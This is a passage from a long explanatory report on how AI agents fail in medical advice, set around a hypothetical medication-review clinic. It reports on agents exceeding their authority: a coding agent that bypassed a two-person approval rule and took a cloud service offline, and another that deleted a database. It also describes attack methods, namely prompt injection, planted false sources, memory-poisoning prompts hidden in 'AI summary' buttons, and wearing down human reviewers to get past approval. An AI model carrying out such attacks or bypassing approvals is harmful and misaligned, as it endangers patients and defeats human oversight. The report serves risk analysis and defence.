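| Reliability of each step | Chance that 20 steps are all right | Steps at which the chance falls below half |
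|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 35 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Small gains in reliability matter a great deal over long tasks. Cutting the error rate per step from 2% to 1% roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can take before an error becomes more likely than not.

Real agents can do better than this because they sometimes notice their mistakes. An agent that makes an error in 2% of steps but promptly corrects half of those errors does as well as one that is 99% reliable at each step.

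Errors may also cluster. Suppose 100 reviews, each with 20 steps, contain 40 errors in total, an error rate of 2% per step. If the errors were independent, about 67 reviews would have none. If each affected review had four errors, 90 reviews would have none and the other ten would be badly wrong.

Errors cluster partly because a model's mistakes can make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. They then altered the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even the larger ones. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

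That immunity is less useful than it sounds, because Sinha and colleagues counted a step as right if the model added the new number correctly to its existing total, even if that total was wrong. By that measure, an agent that misread the blood test and then calculated every dose correctly from its misreading would make only one error, even though every dose that depended on the test could be wrong.

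Agents that write software also do worse after a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a GPT-4 agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of the gap may arise because edits fail more often on hard tasks.

The same problem affects estimates of how failure rates change during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person, but later concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Agents tend to fail early on the hard tasks, so those still running are mostly doing easy ones. A clinic therefore can't work out how reliable a 20-step review is from tests of single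 steps, and has to test whole reviews.

### Finding the decisive step

When a review goes wrong, the agent's developer needs to know which step to fix, and it may not be the step with the first mistake. Suppose the agent misreads the blood test at step 4, rereads it correctly at step 7 and forgets the codeine allergy at step 12. Preventing the error at step 4 would not change the advice.

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) define the critical step as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. They collected 170 failed runs from areas such as online retail, cloud computing and web research, and annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each. Three people independently annotated 30 runs and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

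The published percentages imply that misread tool output was the critical failure in 52 of the 170 runs, more than any other category. Only one run failed from an invalid tool call. A developer who monitored only tool error messages would miss most of these failures, because the tool worked and the agent misunderstood the result.

The researchers' diagnostic tool, AgentRx, works in three stages:

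1. It writes checks based on the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run so far.
2. It applies the relevant checks at each step and logs every violation with its evidence. For example, when a retail agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, AgentRx recounted them in the tool's output.
3. A language model reads the run, the log and a checklist of yes-or-no questions about nine categories of failure. It then names the critical step and its category.

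The table shows how often AgentRx named exactly the right step, compared with the same language model without the log or checklist.

| Tasks | Median steps per run | Model alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Online retail | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

AgentRx did best on the cloud incidents, where a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. On the two sets of long runs, it found the critical step less than half the time. The results are also for the version of AgentRx that did best in each area, so a developer who had to choose one version in advance would probably see smaller gains.

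The violation log can also mislead the model. In one run, an agent based its plan on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF, but AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety block that occurred much later.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a tool that converts the run into a graph called a behavioral abstraction. The graph records each step's purpose, reasoning and action, and links steps that depend on each other. AgentScope checks the graph against rules for ten failure modes. One is "context miss", in which the agent overlooks relevant information from earlier in the run, as with the codeine allergy. A language model then picks the rule violation that best explains the bad outcome.

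Bi and colleagues took 303 successful runs, inserted a fault that made each one fail, and tested whether AgentScope could locate the fault. It found the exact step in 28% to 35% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it also received the correct solution. Models that read the raw log in one pass found the step in at most 3.6% of runs. This test favors AgentScope, because the inserted faults came from the same ten failure modes that its rules cover. On 58 failures from an existing collection, AgentScope found the annotator-marked step in 22% to 26% of runs. With GPT-5.1, reading the log step by step worked about as well.

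Annotators may also disagree about which step was decisive. In one of the 58 failures, the annotators had marked step 4, where a web agent opened a page of search results without extracting anything. Bi and colleagues consider that step reasonable exploration and blame later steps in which the agent kept clicking the same page. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement between annotators, measured with a multi-annotator version of kappa, was 0.91 on customer-service tasks but 0.67 on longer coding tasks.

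Low accuracy scores are hard to interpret without a simple comparison. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on every benchmark tested, a strong strategy is to always name either the first step or the last, depending on where the decisive steps tend to fall.

A more reliable way to identify a decisive step is to change it and see whether the outcome changes. *ReCast* (2026) describes a collection of 12,326 failed runs made this way, each by inserting an error that turned a success into a failure. A developer could do the reverse by correcting a suspect step and rerunning the review from there. All these methods start with a run already known to have failed, so they help to explain a bad recommendation after a doctor or pharmacist has caught it.

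### False consensus among medical agents

Some developers assign a case to several agents, hoping the agents will catch each other's mistakes. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested six designs for such teams on 14,400 cases, using multiple-choice questions about medicine and medical images. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and several designs gave the agents roles such as radiologist or surgeon. A separate model checked the discussions for ten kinds of failure.

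| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Misreading or inventing basic facts | 16.6% |
| Reading the case | Neglecting the image or other required input | 4.6% |
| Discussion | Repeating initial views without new evidence | 98.4% |
| Discussion | Giving generic reasoning in a specialist role | 42.7% |
| Discussion | Assigning a specialty that does not fit the case | 22.7% |
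| Discussion | Leaving contradictory claims unresolved | 9.3% |
| Decision | Trusting an agent's role or style over the evidence | 28.8% |
| Decision | Changing position between rounds without new information | 18.5% |
| Decision | Ignoring contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.5% |
| Decision | Overriding a correct minority | 5.1% |

One agent's misreading can lead a team of agents to a false consensus. In a pathology case, an agent chose the correct answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on the false description instead of going back to the image, and the team unanimously chose a wrong answer.

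Role labels can also give an opinion more weight than it deserves. In a case involving a pelvic scan, two specialist agents stuck with the same answer, but the agent writing the conclusion followed the agent labeled "Radiology" instead. That label was weak evidence of expertise, because the same model had written all the opinions. In another case, three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer, and the summary described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

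Trusting roles over evidence became more common in later rounds, rising from 35.3% of first summaries to 68.8% of third ones. Selection probably explains some of this increase, since several of the designs stop once the agents agree, so only disputed cases continue.

The rates are approximate because the automated checker made mistakes. Physicians rejected 48 of the 200 flags they reviewed and found six failures among 200 steps the checker had passed. Repetition, the most common failure, is also the least informative, because agents that are right from the start often repeat themselves too.

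These failures don't reliably predict wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues' results allow 144 comparisons between a team and a single model, each on about 100 questions. Teams scored higher in 57, lower in 70 and the same in 17. One design, HealthcareAgent, accounts for 18 of the 70 losses, and without it gains and losses are equal at 52 each. Yet HealthcareAgent gave roles more weight than evidence in only 10.6% of its final summaries. MedAgents did so in 49.4% of cases but scored higher than a single model as often as it scored lower. The audit therefore supports the claim that agreement between agents is a poor second opinion more strongly than the claim that teams give worse answers.

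### When a team improves the advice

Teams of models do improve advice in some settings. They made fewer omissions and hallucinated less than single models in the study of emergency stroke treatment, and they also did better in NOHARM. New evidence seems to matter more than extra agents. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in which agents debated an answer. On questions that required combining several facts, letting the agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

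Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates (35%). But agents kept a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed debates, compared with 8% of successful ones. Some of that difference is expected, because a team that never corrects a serious error will usually end with a wrong answer. Teams whose agents all used the same model had more trouble recovering than mixed teams, possibly because their members overlooked the same errors.

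The accuracy of the first answers also matters. On the medical questions in Pitre and colleagues' study, about 60% of debates that began with a wrong majority ended with the right answer, but the majority began wrong in about 93% of all the medical debates, so there were unusually many errors to correct. On ethics questions, where most first answers were right, debates turned a correct majority into a wrong one almost four times as often as the reverse.

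The medical audit shows a similar pattern. On its hardest set of questions, where single models scored 17% to 66%, teams did better in 13 of 24 comparisons and worse in 6. On US licensing exam questions, where single models scored 81% to 94%, teams did better in 6 and worse in 16.

How much a second agent helps may also depend on the kind of advice. On a multiple-choice question, it can only confirm or replace the first agent's answer, but on a treatment plan it can add something the first agent left out. For the medication review, a second agent would be most useful if it read the blood test and the allergy list itself. If it read only the first agent's summary, it would probably repeat a misread kidney value, and the doctor would see two agents agreeing on the wrong dose.

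## Failures caused by attackers

The model could make the false claim that the liver breaks down gabapentin on its own, which is an accidental failure, or someone could plant text in the patient's record that leads the agent to write it, which is an induced failure. Either way, the patient gets the wrong dose and breaks a hip, and the doctor can't tell from the recommendation which kind of failure it is.

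| | Accidental failure | Induced failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A weak model, missing data or a skipped lookup | A person who wants different advice |
| Likelihood | Fairly stable across similar cases, so a sample can estimate it | Depends on who wants to attack, and rises once an attack works |
| Remedy | Improve the model, the data or the lookup | Block the route, remove the planted text and search for it elsewhere |

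A failure caused by an attacker can also pass checks that would catch an accidental one. For example, an agent might wrongly claim that the liver breaks down gabapentin. A checker that compares the advice with the patient's record would flag the claim if the model had made it up, but accept it if it came from a forged letter in the record. Checking the claim against a separate drug reference would expose the error in either case.

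Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested three small commercial models with and without prompt injection in the same 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant patient with nausea. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%) and 4 of 108 ordinary ones (3.7%). Two turns later, the manipulated advice persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues (69.4%).

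The 94.4% applies only to dialogues that someone attacks. If attackers reached one dialogue in 1,000, attacks would cause about 94 unsafe recommendations per 100,000 dialogues, and accidents would cause about 3,700. Attacks would cause as many unsafe recommendations as accidents only if they reached about 4% of dialogues. However, the attacker chooses the patient and the drug, so those 94 recommendations could do far more harm than the same number of accidental ones.

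The three models are now old. In a small follow-up with one scenario, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide to a pregnant patient in all five attacked runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None of them recommended it without an attack. In both tests the attacker could alter the patient's own messages, which is much more control than most attackers would have.

### How planted text changes advice

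**False instructions in a document** (prompt injection) work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it should analyze as one body of text. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a 2025 Microsoft white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, traces the problem to agents' inability to tell instructions from data.

**A corrupted source** contains false evidence but may contain no instructions. In an example from *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026), a team of medical agents recommended a preventive drug for a newborn exposed to HIV. After the researchers added a note citing expert consensus, the team recommended reassurance instead. Such attacks may need no technical skill. Bryan and colleagues describe a case in which an employee adds praise for themselves to a feedback file used by a performance review agent and receives a better review.

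**A poisoned memory** lasts longer, because the agent stores the false item and uses it in later sessions. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that tried to plant such items. They came from 31 companies, including health, finance and legal services. The companies had hidden the prompts behind buttons offering an AI summary of a web page. A typical prompt told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't establish how often an assistant's later advice changed.

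Making an agent check its memory more reliably can also make it more vulnerable to false instructions that an attacker has planted there. Bryan and colleagues planted one in the memory of an email assistant, which followed it in four of ten test emails. In the other six, the assistant hadn't checked its memory. When the researchers told it to check before every reply, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a routine accuracy test would probably have missed the problem.

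### How often planted text changes advice

For each of 591 medical exam questions, Sakib and colleagues added one passage arguing for a wrong answer. They counted an attack as successful if the system answered correctly without the passage but gave the attacker's answer with it. The table shows the average over eight kinds of attack.

| System | With Qwen3.8-27B | With Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
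| Single model | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| MDAgents (one agent or a team, depending on the case) | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| MedAgents (specialists who discuss until they agree) | 21.7% | Not reported |

Using a team of agents offered little protection because every member read the same planted passage. In MDAgents teams built on Llama, attacks raised the share of records in which most agents agreed on a wrong answer from about one-fifth to almost two-thirds.

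When Sakib and colleagues asked the same models to check the passage separately against the patient's findings, the models rejected it in 84% to 89% of the cases where they had previously followed it. As with misapplied rules, a model can have the knowledge it needs but fail to use it during a larger task.

Web pages can mislead agents too. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to recommend products or services in health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced some of the top search results with pages promoting a chosen brand. On average, 13.4% of attacks led a model to recommend the brand, with rates ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

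Hidden instructions planted in web pages succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average, while a planted set of false sources that cited one another succeeded in 37.2%. Developers seem to have taught models to ignore commands in web pages, but many models still accept false evidence. Even when the false sources failed to win a recommendation, they moved the answer noticeably toward the attacker's aim in 15.0% of cases. These rates assume that the false pages reach the top of the search results, and the study did not measure how often an attacker could achieve that.

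Injected text about a product can make a wary model less likely to recommend it. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) reports that injected text raised a brand's recommendation rate by 23 percentage points in GPT models, but lowered it by 18 points in Claude Sonnet and 46 in Claude Opus. An attacker can therefore cause a model to omit a suitable product by planting suspicious text about it. A hospital that tested only whether attackers could add a drug to the recommendations would miss this failure.

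In finance, the evidence comes mostly from agents that trade, so a wrong judgment leads directly to a loss. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which altered headlines on a single day cut annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. In another, 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

An attack can change a model's advice without making it dangerous. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) grade the results of attacks on medical models from 0 to 4 for clinical harm. They found that defenses that reduced the share of answers graded 2 or higher did not always reduce the share graded 3 or higher. A hospital that compares defenses by their overall success rate could therefore choose one that stops mainly the milder failures. The reported harm rates may be too high, because the researchers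 counted an answer as unsafe whenever the automated grader returned an unusable result, and only 72.8% of its results were usable.

### Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy

Microsoft published its taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. Its red team began with failures it had found in the company's own agents. Other Microsoft groups then reviewed and refined the list, and the team interviewed outside agent developers. Bryan and colleagues call the work a failure mode and effects analysis of current and "envisaged future" systems, so some entries were predictions.

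Microsoft classifies each of the taxonomy's 27 categories as a security or safety failure, and as novel or existing. Security failures cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and typically harm users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents, while existing failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

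| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 categories, such as bias in how an agent ranks its users' competing needs | 6 categories, such as adding a malicious agent to a team |
| Existing | 7 categories, such as hallucinations | 10 categories, such as memory poisoning |

The split between safety and security failures only partly matches the split between accidental and induced failures. "Incorrect permissions" and "loss of data provenance" count as security failures, but both can lead to bad advice without an attacker. A clinic therefore can't count attacks by adding up its security failures.

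Many of the categories, such as memory poisoning, are causes under the definitions used here. Bryan and colleagues list effects separately. The effect closest to a faulty recommendation is "incorrect decision-making", in which flawed information or a flawed process leads a user or the system to a wrong decision. They link this effect to all six novel security categories.

### The June 2026 revision

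Microsoft gave four reasons for revising the taxonomy in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*:

- Open-source agent software had spread faster than its security improved. An audit of one popular system, OpenClaw, found 512 vulnerabilities soon after its launch in January 2026.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual way to connect models to outside tools. Researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in related software in 2025.
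- Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products.
- The red team had spent 12 months attacking agents already in use, which confirmed some of its predictions and contradicted others.

The revision adds seven categories. For an agent that only gives advice, they matter mainly if they can change what it reads or the goal it pursues.

| Added category | What happens | Relevance to an agent that only advises |
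|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside component, such as a plugin, carries harmful instructions | High if it uses outside tools |
| Goal hijacking | The agent pursues an attacker's goal that looks like its real task | High: it could favor one company's drug |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims a false identity or authority | Some, if several agents share the work |
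| Visual attack | An image or screen contains text meant for the agent | High if it works through a screen |
| Session contamination | Material introduced early biases later steps | High: one false entry could distort a whole review |
| MCP or plugin abuse | Someone exploits the connection between agent and tool | High if a drug reference is connected this way |
| Disclosure of capabilities | The agent reveals how it works | Indirect: it helps someone plan an attack |

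Several of the 2025 categories matter at least as much, because false instructions in documents, poisoned memories and corrupted knowledge bases can all change a recommendation directly. Excessive agency, where an agent has more power to act than it needs, matters less for an agent that cannot prescribe, but it can still leak patient records if it has access to them.

Human-in-the-loop bypass may be the most important of these failures, because an agent that gives recommendations depends heavily on a person's approval. The attacker either gets around that approval or persuades the person to approve something harmful. Microsoft's red team exploited this weakness more consistently than any other, partly by wearing reviewers down with repeated requests.

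Microsoft ranks its findings in words such as "very high frequency" and gives no rates. Rates would not make the ranking much more useful to a clinic, because a red team chooses which attacks to try and keeps using those that succeed.

### Whether anyone can estimate the likelihood of an attack

Real attackers look for the rare case that works and then repeat it, which is a problem for FMEA because it scores how often each failure is likely to occur. This works for accidental failures because past rates are a reasonable guide to future ones, provided the model and the patients stay similar.

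Suppose each wording of a planted note has a 1% chance of reliably changing an agent's advice. A tester who tried 100 wordings would expect one success and might call the attack rare, but an attacker who tried as many would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The attacker could then use that wording on every record within reach. The researchers in the finance experiment refined their fake news items in response to the agent's reactions, much as an attacker would.

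The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts this argument for medical devices. Its February 2026 guidance, which the risk-management company Censinet quotes, states that "it is not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood of an incident" from historical data or modeling. Earlier guidance included the same passage and directed attention to how easily someone could exploit a weakness. According to Medcrypt's *Happy Final FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Guidance Day to Those Who Celebrate*, device makers had often dismissed a weakness by asking why anyone would want to attack the device.

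A clinic can still decide which weakness to fix first without knowing how probable each attack is. Censinet lists factors that a device maker can score, including how complex an attack is, what access it requires and whether a user has to do something for it to work. These factors cover exposure and effort but leave out what the attacker stands to gain. Gain seems to matter too, since the 31 companies Microsoft found were all real businesses promoting themselves, using a technique that free software had made as easy as installing a plugin.

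For the medication-review agent, a ranking might look like this. The entries are judgments about the invented clinic.

| Route | Exposure | Effort | Possible gain | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, if the clinic adds web search | Anyone can publish one | Low | Sales of a product through many clinics | High |
| A letter scanned into one patient's record | Anyone whose letters the clinic files | Low | One prescription, perhaps for an opioid | Medium |
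| The clinic's prescribing guideline | Staff who can edit it | High for an outsider | Influence over every patient's advice | Medium |

The chance of harm depends on whether planted text reaches the agent, whether it changes the advice and whether the advice then injures someone. Testers can estimate how often planted text changes the advice by planting some themselves, as Sakib and colleagues did, although the estimate holds only until attackers find a better method. The chance that planted text reaches the agent can only be ranked, because it depends on what people decide to do.

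A ranking can become outdated quickly, because a new tool can make a difficult attack easy. Someone who wants to hurt a particular patient also may not care about money or effort. A clinic can't use the ranking to determine whether attacks will cause more harm than accidents, because "high" and "medium" cannot be compared with an error rate of 3.7%. But the clinic can still use it to decide which tools to give the agent. If the agent can do its work with only the drug reference and the guideline, leaving out web search removes the highest-priority attack route, whatever its true probability.

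## Failures between the agent and the person who decides

A correct recommendation can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the medication-review agent correctly proposes a lower dose of gabapentin. The doctor remembers that the patient complained of pain, assumes the agent missed this and declines the change. The drug keeps building up in the patient's blood, as it did when the doctor signed the false claim about her liver.

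| The recommendation is | The doctor accepts it | The doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Good decision | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Over-reliance | Good decision |

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, is one cause of over-reliance. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. Over-reliance can also have other causes. For example, if the laboratory mislabeled a blood sample, a doctor who checked every available record would still accept the agent's incorrect dose recommendation.

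Automation bias can also lead a doctor to miss something because the agent missed it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice despite contrary evidence from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a doctor who has come to rely on the agent's list may stop asking patients which painkillers they buy.

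Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or opinion on a later judgment. An anchored doctor may check the advice carefully but starts from the agent's answer. A doctor who would have halved a dose might cut it by only a third after seeing the agent propose a cut of a quarter. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so any anchoring did not cancel the average benefit. It may still have done harm when the AI was wrong.

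### The argument from human review

Hospitals treat a clinician's signature as the last safety net for AI-drafted records, according to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*. The reasoning behind this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A qualified person reviews every recommendation.
2. That person can detect errors.
3. That person has time to look for them.
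4. That person is free to disagree.
5. Therefore, the risk is controlled.

### Does a person review every recommendation?

Clicking "acknowledge" is poor evidence that someone has reviewed an alert. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a study of AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check a patient's record as the clinician fills it in, and returns a green, yellow or red result. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

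Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to the tool and ran it silently for the others. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so access to the alerts had changed little. Korom and colleagues point out that clinicians might have missed an alert, seen it without reading it, or decided against following it. The final record doesn't show which of these happened.

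A required review may also not happen. In one of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A recommending agent can't make such changes itself, but the case shows that an approval rule depends on the software that enforces it.

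### Can reviewers detect errors?

Reviewers catch some kinds of error far better than others. Yesil describes an October 2026 preprint in which researchers randomized 153 children leaving a pediatric emergency department. For each child, doctors either assembled the discharge summary from a standard template or edited a draft by an open-weight model. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

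| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Doctors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 (27%) |

After review, 20 of these 44 errors remained. Doctors had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would have thought the review thorough. The doctors probably caught most of the additions because they had just seen the child and did not need to search the record. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss because it starts from something the doctor wrote. For instance, "PE" can mean physical examination or pulmonary embolism.

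None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy with serious consequences, and families understood both kinds of summary about equally well. But with only 58 AI-drafted summaries, a rate of serious errors as high as one in 20 could have gone undetected by chance.

Experience only partly helps people resist wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

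| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't include the radiologists' accuracy without suggestions, so the gap combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* randomized physicians to error-free or deliberately flawed advice from GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% in each group chose to consult the model on the six invented cases. The flawed-advice group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The effect on those who consulted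 the model was presumably larger than the group average.

Physicians seem to do better with AI advice when they can see which answers may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a color-coded rating of its answer to each case, averaged from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so physicians could have found some of the errors they missed.

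Reasons and sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a model. They adopted 34% of its correct recommendations when no cited source seemed to support them and 77% when one did. But they also resisted fewer incorrect recommendations when a source seemed to support them, 35% compared with 92%. The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so the comparison is not a randomized test of citations.

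The strongest evidence in favor of reviewers comes from a crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI prediction in only 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%). That rate is low largely because the AI was wrong in only 120 readings. The pathologists were misled in about 10% of those, still far better than the radiologists did. The pathologists could inspect the same slide as the model, whereas a doctor reviewing medicines sees little of what the agent looked up. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify.

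### Do reviewers have time?

Clinics often adopt these tools to save time, but checking their output uses up the time saved. If the medication-review agent saves a doctor ten minutes of lookups, the doctor loses those ten minutes by repeating every lookup.

JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, describes a study in which six emergency physicians in South Korea wrote discharge notes for 50 cases. When they edited a model's draft instead of writing alone, the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds. The edited notes were more complete than those the doctors wrote alone (4.23 against 4.03 on a five-point scale), but less complete than the unedited drafts (4.34). The doctors' editing apparently removed some useful content.

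Fatigue may make doctors consult a tool less often, which would produce under-reliance rather than automation bias. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that emergency doctors used an accurate tool less as their shifts went on, and attributes this to exhaustion. A hospital that tests a tool only with rested volunteers could miss both under-reliance and automation bias.

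Advice also has to arrive before the clinician acts. Penda first planned to run its checks when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take them back. Penda moved the checks earlier and cut the average response time to under three seconds. It also chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, although slower reasoning models can handle some difficult health questions better.

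### Are reviewers free to disagree?

Penda's clinicians always had the final say, but disagreeing with the tool counted against them. To encourage use of the tool, managers told each clinician how often their visits ended with an unresolved red alert and how they ranked among their colleagues. Clinicians with poor scores also received coaching. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it.

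Independent physicians found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, compared with 33.6% of those that ended with a green result. They found no significant treatment error in the other 31.9% of visits with a red alert, so a clinician who was right to reject the alert in one of those visits would have received a worse score for it.

A hospital could reduce this pressure by scoring clinicians on whether they were right to accept or reject advice, rather than on how often they accepted it. This would take more work, because somebody has to review the cases.

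### What people can notice, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues argue that what people can do about a failure depends critically on how an organization deploys the agent, as well as on the model. They drew 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them by when the interaction broke down. A person took part at every step in the 453 low-autonomy incidents but not in the 242 high-autonomy ones. Some incidents count under several failure modes.

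| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance (where information came from) | 184 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation (going beyond the request) | 170 | 91 |
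| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 |
| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | Unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency | 49 | 5 |

Unclear provenance and undetected failures matter most for an agent that gives recommendations, because both weaken the human review of its output. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication, and the department could still correct the report. By contrast, when a coding agent deleted a database in about nine seconds,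 the owner had no chance to intervene.

Two coders agreed well on a sample of 139 incidents, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes. The collection is incomplete. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had not selected and found 23 relevant incidents, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes.

The incidents also don't isolate the effect of deployment, because they involve different models doing different tasks. The Nairobi study comes closer, since the clinics used one tool throughout. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower among clinicians with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance. After Penda had made the tool faster, refined its alerts and started coaching, they were 12.7% lower. Some of that improvement may have come from practice.

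### Good advice that clinicians reject

A reviewer who caught every error could still make care worse by rejecting good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomized 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without a language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted physicians. Physicians in the NOHARM study also left out appropriate advice from the model.

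Clinicians also disregard sound advice about real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda, in which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

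The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses involved following it in part or in full. Partial acceptance therefore seems to be a larger problem than outright rejection, and an audit that recorded only "accepted" or "rejected" would not show this.

### Comparison with unaided practice

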